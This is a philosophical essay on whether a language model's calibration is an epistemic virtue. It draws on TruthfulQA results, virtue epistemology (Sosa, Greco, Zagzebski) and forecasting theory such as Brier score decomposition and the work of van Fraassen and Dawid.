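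Wagner and Abend class a prompt containing worked questions and answers as response prediction, in which they say an accurate model should put nearly all its probability on its best guess. Nakkiran and colleagues used that sort of prompt, yet their base models spread their probability in proportion to how often they were right. This result doesn't refute Wagner and Abend, who are describing an ideal, but it suggests that their objection about responses applies mainly to post-trained models. Their objection about completions also applies to base models, and answering it requires looking at what Nakkiran and colleagues counted as correct.

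### The answer key as a stand-in for truth

In the theorem on answer calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues use the answer key both to determine which answers count as correct and to provide the reference answers for computing the model's loss. The theorem links calibration to loss without assuming that the key's answers are true.

Suppose someone compiled a set of questions about omens and took the reference answers from superstitious people, such as that a smashed mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model that gave these answers with probabilities matching their frequency in the key would have perfect answer calibration, and the theorem would hold for it as it does for a model tested on trivia. Answer calibration in the experiments is related to truth only because the people who made the trivia and maths questions chose mostly true answers.

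Every test of accuracy needs an answer key, so relying on one isn't a flaw in the experiments, but it does change what they are evidence for. In a list of trivia questions, each question is usually followed by the right answer, so a model that is unsure what comes next is also unsure which answer is right. The worked examples in the prompt help by indicating that the text is such a list. Calibration about the next text then gives calibration about truth, as the condition requires.

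Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble the training text. The exclusion is reasonable for a theory of how calibration arises, but it removes the cases that would best show whether predicting text and judging claims are different tasks. If a test qualifies only when its answer key agrees with what people tend to write, success on it can't show that a model tracks truth where the truth differs from what people write.

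### TruthfulQA

Some of a model's false answers come from poor learning. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A better predictor of text should make fewer mistakes like this. But it should produce more of what *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in the training text.

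TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer incorrectly because of a false belief. The researchers tested an initial batch on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

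Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, scored 58% and 21%.

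With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the results for GPT-3 changed with size as follows:

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models were generally less truthful. The table shows that this was partly because the smallest model gave more answers that were true but useless, about 23% of its answers compared with about 2% for the largest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Answers that were both truthful and informative became slightly more common with size, but false answers increased much more, from 63% to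 about 80%.

A multiple-choice version of the test avoids this complication, because a model can't score by being vague. Lin and colleagues calculated what share of the total probability a model gave to a set of true and false answers went to the true ones. Larger models again did worse, and none did significantly better than guessing. This is more direct evidence for the view that predicting text and judging claims are different tasks, because it measures the model's probabilities themselves.

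A weakness of TruthfulQA is that it dropped questions the largest GPT-3 got right, which was bound to make that model look worse than the smaller ones. But truthfulness also declined with size in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that played no part in the selection. Its share of truthful answers fell from 44% to 27% between the smallest and largest versions. On the 380 questions that hadn't been tried out beforehand, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.28.

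The wording of the questions doesn't explain the decline either. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary question about trivia or common sense, and larger models answered these versions more truthfully. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. The researchers say they can't rule out subtler weaknesses, but the results fit the idea that larger models had learned more facts and more myths.

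Lin and colleagues' paper also includes later results from three model families whose largest versions improved with size instead of declining. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. Without that training, the performance of Anthropic's model still declined with size. The third family, Gopher, was pretrained on text that its developers had filtered more heavily for scientific and other high-quality sources. If better text explains Gopher's improvement, then pretraining can lead models towards the truth when the corpus does, as the corpus-share condition implies.

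By 2025 the most capable models often had the top scores on TruthfulQA, so it is no longer true that more capable models do worse on this test. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. These scores support the one-competence view less than they seem to, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a post-trained assistant and its score doesn't show what text prediction achieves alone. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training.

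High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may not mean much. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has only two options per question, but according to *judging by the cover*, a basic classifier can distinguish its true answers from its false ones using six surface features, such as word count and whether the answer opens with a negation.

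### Whether predicting text requires knowing the facts

A defender of the one-competence view can reply that predicting text requires knowing facts, such as the capital of Australia, and that this holds even for predicting mistakes. A model that can predict whether an author will repeat a myth or correct it has to represent both the myth and the correction. On this reply, a model's false answers on TruthfulQA show only that it was predicting what a careless author would write.

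The results on the edited questions support part of this reply. GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, and its larger versions gave more true answers to these ordinary questions. The reply also explains why worked examples help, because they show the model what sort of author to expect.

Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3, so their results can also test whether the model repeated misconceptions only because it was imitating a careless author. If it had learned the correct answers, prompting it to imitate a careful author should produce them.

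| Prompt | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Encourages truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Encourages untruthful answers | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The prompt for truthful answers nearly tripled GPT-3's share of truthful answers, but most of the gain came from answers that gave no information. The share that were both truthful and informative rose by only about three percentage points. GPT-3 became more cautious, which has some value, but there was little sign that it could give many more correct answers if it were predicting a more truthful author. Lin and colleagues expected such prompts to help larger models more, so the result could be different for a base model trained today.

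Even if a base model has learned the facts, its token probabilities still have to follow the text to keep its loss low. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which about 80% of American adults said that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they weren't sure. A model that predicts what such a group would write should give "flat" a probability of 0.1, even if its training data included all the evidence against it. Anyone who sampled its replies would read that the Earth is flat about one time in ten. The evidence would help the model predict what an astronomer writes, but it shouldn't change the 0.1 for this group.

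The reply gives good reason to think that a strong predictor of text knows a great deal. But the one-competence view also needs the probability of a word to be the model's confidence in the claim the word expresses, and the reply doesn't show that. The probability and the confidence are close when the context, such as a trivia list or a good encyclopedia, points to authors who are usually right and who write down what they know. They differ when the likely authors share a mistake, and a context that points to experts doesn't help if the experts share it too. It doesn't help with the rain forecasts either, since those forecasters were already experts.

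Forecasters can close that gap by writing "60% chance of rain" instead of "rain". Wagner and Abend want language models to do the same and state probabilities in their answers, which they call second-order prediction. If the goal is accuracy, exaggeration then doesn't help, because the accurate answer is the model's actual estimate. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls this "the only theoretically sound method" of getting probabilities about the world from a model. That is a little too strong by Wagner and Abend's own account, which also allows getting them from completions when the text faithfully reports what its writers saw.

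Wagner and Abend admit that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that these are better calibrated than token probabilities. They attribute the poor calibration to the models' knowledge and reasoning, which developers can improve, rather than to the method. But a base model produces "60%" the same way it produces "rain", by predicting what someone would write. Pretraining would teach it to copy the confidence of overconfident authors, so Wagner and Abend's proposal relies on post-training to teach a model to state probabilities that fit the facts.

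## The case that the answer depends on what a virtue is

Philosophers use the term "epistemic virtue" for both abilities and character traits. Two people could therefore agree on everything a base model does and still disagree about whether its calibration is an epistemic virtue. On the third position, the answer depends on which kind of quality they mean.

### Abilities and character traits

Virtue reliabilists count any stable ability that reliably leads to the truth as an epistemic virtue, such as good eyesight or a good memory. Ernest Sosa introduced this idea to contemporary epistemology in 1980. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, he defines a virtue relative to an environment, a field of propositions and a set of conditions. Within those limits, something in a person's inner nature must lead them mostly to truths and away from errors. Eyesight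 is a virtue for telling the colours of nearby things in daylight, but not at midnight. John Greco, another reliabilist, counts both innate faculties and acquired habits as virtues if they enable someone to arrive at the truth in some field.

A base model that is good at trivia seems to fit Sosa's definition. Its inner nature is the trained network, the field is trivia, and the conditions are a prompt with worked examples and no written-out reasoning. But the model's accuracy, not its calibration, satisfies the definition. A model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident is perfectly calibrated and mostly wrong. So calibration could be part of a reliabilist virtue, or a lesser excellence of its own, but it can't be a complete reliabilist virtue by itself.

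Virtue responsibilists think of epistemic virtues as character traits, such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" and requires both a motive and reliable success. An open-minded person considers views that conflict with her own because she wants the truth, and she usually succeeds in giving them a fair hearing. James Montmarquet considers the chief virtue to be epistemic conscientiousness, a desire to reach the truth and avoid error. He adds that a fanatic may have this desire, so a good thinker also needs qualities that regulate it, such as impartiality and a sense of her own fallibility.

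The definition of next-token calibration does not include a desire for truth. The obvious answers, both of which need qualifying, are therefore that it counts as a virtue under reliabilism, at least in a model that answers trivia questions correctly, but not under responsibilism.

### What a prediction aims at

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, uses an archer to explain his theory of knowledge. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the arrow hit the target by luck. Sosa treats belief as a performance that aims at truth, and knowledge as apt belief.

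Sosa's theory also applies to performances that aren't deliberate. He says that thermostats, hearts and puppets can all perform well or badly. He grants that thermostats and hearts have aims, but says they aren't agents because those aims don't motivate them. So a language model could perform aptly even if it has no mind.

Whether a performance succeeds depends on its aim. Suppose a base model is given the text "If you smash a mirror, you will have" and correctly predicts that the document continues "seven years of bad luck". If the model's aim is to predict the next token, the prediction is apt, meaning that it is accurate because of the model's skill. But the completed sentence is false as a claim about mirrors, so the same performance fails as a judgement.

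True answers are harder to classify. Whether a perfect predictor of text is also calibrated about truth depends on how often the writers of that text are right. When its confidence does match the truth, the writers' reliability seems to play the same role as the second gust of wind that blows an archer's diverted arrow back on target.

A good reply for Sosa is that every competence depends on circumstances. *Virtue Epistemology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of a competence as a disposition that makes success highly likely "in appropriately normal conditions". Eyesight needs decent light, but nobody thinks that seeing well in decent light is just luck. Text that is mostly true may be a normal condition for a language model in the same way. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, adds that for Sosa, which conditions count as normal depends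 partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. If people want models for trivia, a list of trivia questions may well be a normal condition.

A model's probabilities can indicate when it is likely to be wrong about trivia, but not about questions on which most writers share a mistake. People in poor light can usually tell that they aren't seeing well, but a model has no comparable sign when everyone in its training text repeats the same error. Nothing in the text marks the claim as an error, so the model gives it as high a probability as it would give a fact.

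The reply also assumes that a base model's performance aims at answering correctly. On Sosa's account, a performance can get its aim from its function, whether biological, psychological or social. Pretraining selects networks for low log loss, which suggests that the function is to predict tokens. But developers spend heavily on base models because they want systems that can answer questions, and someone who types a trivia question into a base model is using it for that. If this use gives the model's output a social function, a calibrated answer could be apt as an answer. Sosa's theory doesn't obviously settle which function counts, and the reliabilist verdict on answer calibration depends on it.

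### Judging and guessing

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa divided belief into two kinds, functional beliefs and judgements. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that functional beliefs include the representations of our surroundings that guide us without our thinking about them. They aim at accuracy as a heartbeat aims at circulation. A judgement is a deliberate answer to the question of whether something is so. Nolfi (2017), in *Functional belief and judgmental belief*, describes it as an intentional affirmation in which the believer tries to affirm truthfully and reliably enough.

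Sosa illustrates the extra condition with an eye exam. A patient reads a chart whose letters shrink line by line. Near the bottom he is no longer sure whether he is seeing an E or an F, but he keeps answering, and year after year he is right every time without knowing it. Sosa says the patient is in effect guessing. He is trying to give the right letter but not to do so reliably, because he doesn't know that he can.

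Unlike this patient, a calibrated model seems to have confidence that matches its reliability. But on Sosa's theory, that confidence must also guide what the thinker affirms. Sosa compares an archer in a competition, who must shoot when his turn comes, with a hunter, who can pick her shots. He calls the hunter's shot "meta-apt" if her skill in choosing shots leads her to take an appropriate risk, and holding fire can be meta-apt too. A meta-apt shot is fully apt if it hits the target because of that skill.

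Brogaard (2023), in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, gives the example of seeing a car at dusk. You can safely judge that it is a car, but you should suspend judgement about whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black in that light.

Calibrated probabilities are what a hunter needs, but a base model is in the competitor's position because it must assign probabilities to the next token at every point, however flat they are. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) similarly observes that a model trained to continue text doesn't by default decline to continue. If developers built a system that answered only when an estimate like P(IK) was high enough, it might have something like the hunter's skill. That skill would belong to the whole system, including the rule for when to answer, and pretraining alone would not have produced it.

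Some philosophers reject Sosa's demanding notion of judgement. *A simpler model of judgment* argues that a judgement need only aim at being correct, not at being correct through competence. This would make the patient's guesses harder to distinguish from judgements, but it would do little to make a base model's predictions count as judgements, because the model is still predicting the next token rather than whether a claim is true.

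### Whose ability it is

Reliabilists also face the objection that a reliable process may not belong to the thinker in the right way. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour thought the belief irrational because, from his own point of view, Norman has no reason to hold it.

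Greco answers cases like this by requiring cognitive integration. An ability is part of someone's cognitive character only if it is stable and works together with their other abilities, so that the rest of what they know can correct it. The person doesn't have to monitor or endorse the ability consciously. Eyesight meets the requirement because people stop trusting their eyes when something they see can't be right. On the usual reading, Norman's clairvoyance fails it because nothing else in his mind is connected to the clairvoyance.

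Prediction is practically all a base model does, so it isn't an isolated faculty. A better test is whether the model's answers constrain one another. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a common inconsistency with a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but gives "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Betz and Richardson's small models were also incoherent after pretraining. By contrast, the model's confidence rose in the rodeo hall of fame example when it was given the article, although that model had extra training too.

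Newer models are probably more consistent than these, but integration can still conflict with good text prediction. If different kinds of writers favour different wordings of a question, and some of those writers are more often wrong, a perfect predictor should answer the same question differently depending on its wording.

Greco's theory of credit raises a further difficulty. As Brogaard explains it, someone deserves credit for a true belief only if their own reliable faculties are the most important part of why they got it right. Jennifer Lackey objected with the case of Morris, who arrives in Chicago and asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by's knowledge explains this better than anything about Morris does. Sosa replied that Morris still deserves partial credit, because he has some ability to tell whether an informant is reliable.

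A base model's informants are the people who wrote its training text. Unlike Morris, who would walk past a man who seemed drunk, a base model that detects a careless author will predict a careless answer. So a good base model deserves the credit for predicting the text, but when the text is true, much of the credit for that belongs to the writers.

Sosa ranks unmonitored abilities below monitored ones. He calls apt belief animal knowledge, and says reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that one's belief is apt. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) recommends his theory for thinking about artificial agents and human-machine teams. Researchers who measure a model's calibration and decide when to trust it could supply the reflective part, but the reflective knowledge would then belong to the team of researchers and model.

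### Whether a motive for truth adds anything

The responsibilists' negative answer is open to the opposite objection. If two thinkers are equally reliable, it may seem pointless to ask which of them loves the truth.

Montmarquet thinks motive does matter. He argues that if we discovered that a demon had arranged the world so that careful, open-minded inquiry leads away from the truth, we wouldn't conclude that Galileo had been intellectually vicious. He also points out that Ptolemy and Newton seem about equally virtuous as thinkers, though Newton was much more successful. These examples show that we admire people for more than their success, but not that a reliable ability without a motive is any worse as a way of getting to the truth.

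Simple knowledge does not seem to require a motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone working late when the electricity fails, who knows at once, just by seeing, that the lights have gone out. Zagzebski makes some room for cases like this. On her account, as Brogaard reports it, young children and animals can know things if they use their faculties much as a virtuous person would, at least where such a person would see no reason to question the belief. A base model's answer about the capital of Australia may resemble these cases, but Zagzebski's definition of knowledge still requires a disposition to be moved by the truth, such as delight in discovering it.

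A better argument for the responsibilist is that nobody observes a thinker's reliability on all questions. Two systems could score the same on a trivia test even if one was built to find true answers and the other to continue text. They will give different answers to questions about smashed mirrors, which people often answer with a superstition. Knowing what a system aims at helps us predict how it will do on questions no one has checked, and this is a practical reason to care about more than its track record. An aim built in by training could support the same predictions without any felt desire, though, so the argument supports the responsibilists' interest in aims more than their insistence on motives.

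Reliabilists may also have to require a truth motive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Greco's account of knowledge requires dispositions that people manifest when they are motivated to believe what is true. A strict reading of his account would exclude a base model for much the same reason Zagzebski's does. Brogaard argues that Sosa, too, needs a truth motive for his higher grades of knowledge, and that the two schools are no longer fundamentally different. If she is right, the answer depends less on the choice of school than the third position suggests.

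Nobody has a good test for whether a language model is motivated by truth. Fierro and colleagues adapt Zagzebski's theory by saying that a model knows something if it is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief "is motivated only by truthfulness". They say that how to test for this is an open question, and suggest looking inside the network to distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it. This would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal a motive, since a model can recall a popular myth just as it recalls a fact. Their proposal comes closer to testing for a reliabilist competence. The word "only" also makes their condition stricter than Zagzebski's, since it excludes a scientist who wants both the truth and a promotion.

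### Fast answers and humble ones

*Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, an undated conference-style abstract, tries to combine the two schools. It assigns reliabilist virtues to fast, automatic thinking and responsibilist virtues to slow, controlled thinking, which includes monitoring the fast kind. Statistical models trained on data perform part of the function of fast thinking, and rule-based programs part of the function of slow thinking. A competent AI system would need both sets of virtues, because fast abilities alone would limit it to the contexts where they are reliable.

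The argument for needing both is plausible and doesn't depend on how human minds work. The classification of machines is out of date, because statistical models now write out long chains of reasoning. But the contrast between fast and slow thinking fits one result surprisingly well, since the base models in the 2025 experiments had answer calibration when they replied immediately and lost it when they reasoned first. On this scheme, answer calibration would be a virtue of fast thinking, and would not be evidence of the slow thinking that people usually mean by judgement.

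*The Polite Liar* claims that calibration is not humility. Its example is a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. Every reply has the form "The answer is X", so readers who trust the model will be wrong 30% of the time with no warning. Replies from a humble model with the same accuracy would express uncertainty.

The example separates answer calibration from assertion calibration, but it doesn't separate humility from calibration in general. *The Polite Liar* uses Zagzebski's vocabulary, but it treats virtues in machines as "functional dispositions in output" and drops the motive that she considers essential. What remains is mostly a demand that a model's stated confidence match its evidence, which is close to assertion calibration. *The Polite Liar* also describes a weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain as merely calibrated, and one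 who says "It might rain" as humble. This seems backwards, since the first forecaster has told the listener more about how uncertain she is.

Its explanation of the problem also assumes, without offering data, that training on human preferences harms only a model's wording and leaves its internal calibration intact. The comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests otherwise, because preference training damaged answer calibration there too.

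### Calibration by imitation

A model could be well calibrated in what it says simply because it imitates a well-calibrated person. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* raises a version of this worry, arguing that training on text teaches a model how people express certainty but not how accurate those people turn out to be.

Suppose a doctor says she is 90% sure of certain diagnoses, and nine out of ten of them are correct. A model learns to write diagnoses in her style, with "90% sure" attached. If only 60% of the model's diagnoses are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points. If it later improves and gets 98% right, it is underconfident by 8 points. Copying her words gives the model assertion calibration only while it is exactly as accurate as she is.

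The imitation objection is much weaker against answer calibration than against confidence expressed in words. People who write lists of trivia answers seldom hedge, so a model that merely copied their confidence would be almost certain of every answer. The base models in the 2025 experiments were less certain than that, and their calibration reflected what they themselves had failed to learn.

People also learn by imitation, so learning that way doesn't by itself rule out virtue. Brogaard notes that Aristotle thought we acquire moral virtues mainly through habit and intellectual virtues mainly through teaching. Zagzebski even allows that people can have knowledge before they have the settled habits of a virtuous person, as long as they have the right motive and do what such a person would probably do.

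The test is whether a learner can eventually judge differently from the person they learned from. A medical student may begin by copying a doctor's caution, then see how the patients fare and become more cautious than the doctor about some diagnoses and less about others. Pretraining discourages this, because log loss rewards a base model for repeating the doctor's mistakes whenever doing so helps predict the doctor's text. Further training that rewards correct answers could change this, but a responsibilist would still ask whether it had produced a motive or only a better habit.

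The table gives the verdict of each theory on a model's calibration, taking the three kinds separately.

| Theory | Next-token calibration | Answer calibration | Assertion calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa on apt performance | Part of a skill at predicting text | Part of a virtue where the sources are mostly right, if answering questions is the model's function | Part of a virtue, if the stated confidence tracks the model's own accuracy |
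| Sosa on judgement | No | No, unless the confidence guides whether the model answers | Only if the system affirms claims in order to get them right |
| Greco on integrated abilities | No | Doubtful, because answers can conflict and a motive for truth may be missing | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
| Zagzebski and Montmarquet on character | No | No, without a motive for truth | No, without a motive for truth |
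| *The Polite Liar* on humility | No | No | Largely yes |

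## How much calibration is worth by itself

On a reliabilist view, calibration can be part of an epistemic virtue but not the whole of one. Meteorologists have a good way to tell how large a part, using a forecast score that splits into separate terms for calibration and resolution.

### Splitting a forecaster's score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a statement that turns out true and 0 for one that turns out false. Lower scores are better. Grouping the forecasts by their probability, as in a reliability diagram, gives three terms:

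Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

If b is the share of all the statements that are true, the terms are:

- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- resolution = Σ (group size ÷ total) × (share true in the group − b)²
- calibration error = Σ (group size ÷ total) × (probability − share true in the group)²

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Resolution is high when some groups are mostly true and others mostly false. Calibration error is like ECE, except that the gaps are squared.

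Suppose two forecasters judge the same statements, half of which are true. Forecaster A gives every statement a 50% chance of being true. Forecaster B calls each statement true or false with 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time. The last column shows B's results with each 90% changed to 80%.

| | A | B | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
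| Calibration error | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

B is a better judge than A, despite being worse calibrated. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct using a record of past answers. Relabelling A's forecasts can't improve them, because A gives true and false statements the same probability.

Calibration still matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose a bet pays £1 if B's favoured answer is right and costs £5 if it is wrong. At 90% the bet seems to be worth 40p on average, but at B's real success rate it loses 20p. Someone who listened to A would have turned it down. *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog, explains that people who choose purely on the basis of a calibrated prediction can't do better than to treat it as the true probability. This guarantee doesn't cover people who have other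 information.

A language model that ignored context and wrote gibberish could still be perfectly calibrated over a body of text. It would only have to give each token its overall frequency at every position, so if "the" made up 5% of the tokens, the model would always give it a probability of 5%. When two models are both calibrated over the same text, any difference in their log loss is a difference in resolution.

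### Calibration as the counterpart of truth

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain is not made true by rain or false by a dry day. In *Calibration*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) asks what success could mean for such a judgement. He distinguishes whether an attitude is reasonable, which depends on what the person knew at the time, from whether later events vindicate it. Good reviews can make it reasonable to go to a play, but only a good evening vindicates the decision. He argues that calibration vindicates probability judgements as truth vindicates beliefs.

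Forecaster A is not a serious problem for him. He notes that the Brier score combines calibration with informativeness, and compares the two to the truth and boldness of a scientific theory. Someone who only says that it will either rain or not rain is always right, but that doesn't make truth unimportant. A's forecasts could likewise be successful but uninformative.

Van Fraassen's argument for calibration starts with a forecaster who sorts each day into a class, such as cold, damp days, and announces the frequency of rain in that class. He proves that if her classifications and frequencies are right for the days in question, she is perfectly calibrated. The days on which she says 60% may come from several classes, but it rains on 60% of the days in each class, and therefore on 60% of them overall. The proof also works for a forecaster who puts every day in one class, so it doesn't show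 that a calibrated forecaster has sorted the days well.

Van Fraassen then derives a minimum standard of reasonableness: something could in principle vindicate the judgement. In his example, a person in Toronto looks up the chance of precipitation in an almanac and says it is one in five, then sees a cold, overcast sky and says the chance of snow is one in three. Snow is precipitation, so no collection of days could have snow on a third of them and precipitation on only a fifth. He proves that a person's probabilities meet the standard exactly when they obey the laws of probability. This explains why our probabilities should obey those laws, but the standard is easy to meet, since forecaster A meets it too.

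### What forecasters can expect of themselves

Statisticians call probabilities coherent if they obey the laws of probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a forecaster who announces a probability each day, learns the outcome and updates. He proves that if she is coherent, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for any endless series of days that someone selects without knowing their outcomes, such as those on which she says about 30%.

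This means she can't learn that she is miscalibrated. Suppose that every day she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the weather turns out warmer than that on 80% of days. She knew the earlier results each time she named a new temperature, so she must regard the run as bad luck. If she corrects her forecasts for it, she is incoherent. Dawid thinks the result counts against the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster has that much faith in her own calibration. He doesn't recommend ignoring the record.

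Oakes (1985) replied that for any forecasting method, events could follow a rule that makes its forecasts miscalibrated. For example, rain could be only 20% likely whenever the forecaster says 80%.

A language model's probabilities for whole texts are coherent by construction, because they are products of its next-token probabilities. But coherence over strings of tokens doesn't guarantee coherence over claims, and Betz and Richardson's models lacked coherence over claims after pretraining. Similarly, a model that writes by sampling from its own probabilities is calibrated over its output, even if it has had no training. Calibration over text that people wrote is an achievement, because it also depends on how people write.

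Dawid's result also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback, people who regard a set of events as interchangeable can expect to be calibrated on them only if they also regard them as independent. A model reading a document gets this feedback, because it sees each token before it predicts the next. In a quiz it usually doesn't find out which answers were right, and one mistaken belief may affect many of its answers.

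### Accuracy as a rival

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, objected in 1985 that scoring forecasters on calibration gives them a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster has said 80% on ten days and it rained on six of them. The next morning she is certain of rain. If she says 80%, her record for 80% forecasts rises to seven out of eleven, which is closer to 80%. If she honestly says 100%, that record stays at six out of ten. The Brier score removes this incentive because, when it rains, a forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 100% receives none.

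In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce argued that credences, or degrees of belief, should aim at accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. He reached van Fraassen's conclusion without using calibration. For any incoherent credences, Joyce proved, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens. In the Toronto example, changing both credences to 4/15, or about 27%, reduces the total squared error in every case:

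| Weather | Error with 1/5 and 1/3 | Error with 4/15 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.084 | 1.076 |
| Other precipitation | 0.751 | 0.609 |
| Dry | 0.151 | 0.142 |

Accuracy therefore gives the same reason to obey the laws of probability, and it also ranks forecaster B above A. Its weakness is that it depends on how hard the questions are. Dunn gives an example in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*. A blue patch in a tree is a blue jay 95% of the time, but a red patch is a cardinal only 70% of the time, because berries are red too. Suppose one birdwatcher has a credence of 0.95 that a blue patch is a blue jay, a second has a credence of 0.7 that a red patch is a cardinal, and a third has a credence of only 0.6 that a blue patch is a blue jay. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.17. The third birdwatcher scores better than the second, even though the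 second has the best possible credence given a red patch and the third's credence is much too low given a blue one.

Dunn concludes that reliability is a matter of calibration, not accuracy, but his example compares people judging different things. When the first and third birdwatchers judge the same blue patches, accuracy ranks them correctly. For language models, this suggests comparing accuracy scores only on the same questions. When the questions differ in difficulty, calibration could be used to check for misplaced confidence.

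### Calibrated over which cases

Reliabilists usually assess a way of forming beliefs by the share of the resulting beliefs that are true. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so Dunn assesses a way of forming credences by its calibration. This requires deciding which cases to count, a difficulty often called the reference-class problem.

Dunn counts both the actual cases and those that would arise in similar circumstances, to rule out luck. He imagines a professor who lies to the first student who asks him a question each day, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. Jane always happens to be an even-numbered visitor, so she has learned only truths from him, but asking him is not a reliable method.

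Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, considered calibration in 1986 and rejected it, because a person could be perfectly calibrated by holding every opinion with the same confidence, like the quiz model that gave every answer 0.72. Dunn replies that such a match between confidence and accuracy is usually an accident and would disappear as the person formed new opinions.

The reply works less well when the match is stable. Dunn describes 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a break. One diagnostic method gives every patient a 0.7 probability of a break. Another gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a break, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom have a break. If these proportions hold in hospitals generally, both methods count as perfectly reliable on Dunn's theory. But the second has a better Brier score (0.17 compared with 0.21, where lower is better),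 and a patient in severe pain has good reason to prefer it.

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, argues that calibration isn't enough to justify a credence, because a calibrated forecaster can ignore evidence. If it rains on 20% of days, she can say 20% every day and be calibrated. But if she gets strong evidence that it will rain on Wednesday, 20% is no longer justified for that day. Tang doesn't think justification is a matter of accuracy either. Someone who sees only the silhouette of a horse should have a middling credence that it is a horse, and that credence can be fully justified even though it can't get a perfect Brier score. In his own theory, whether a credence is justified depends on the evidence behind it. Pettigrew (2017), in *What is justified credence?*, objects that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why justification, as they define it, is worth having.

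Dawid's theorem suggests the stricter standard of calibration over every class of cases that someone could pick out in advance. If rain comes in spells, a forecaster who always says 20% may be calibrated over the year but not over days after rain. The first method of diagnosing fingers fails this standard for patients in severe pain. To meet it, a forecaster has to use all the evidence that distinguishes one class from another, so she needs resolution as well. Meeting it would be worth a great deal, although calibration over one broad class is worth little by itself.

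The usual measure of next-token calibration pools a very broad class of predictions. Van Fraassen shows how this can mislead by imagining a person who gives rain a probability of 1/6, gives no rain 1/6 too, and gives 1/6 to each of a thousand throws of a fair die coming up one. Her calibration over all 1,002 judgements will probably be good, although her two judgements about rain are inconsistent. In ordinary text, easy predictions about spelling, grammar and stock phrases can likewise outnumber predictions about disputed claims in medicine or politics.

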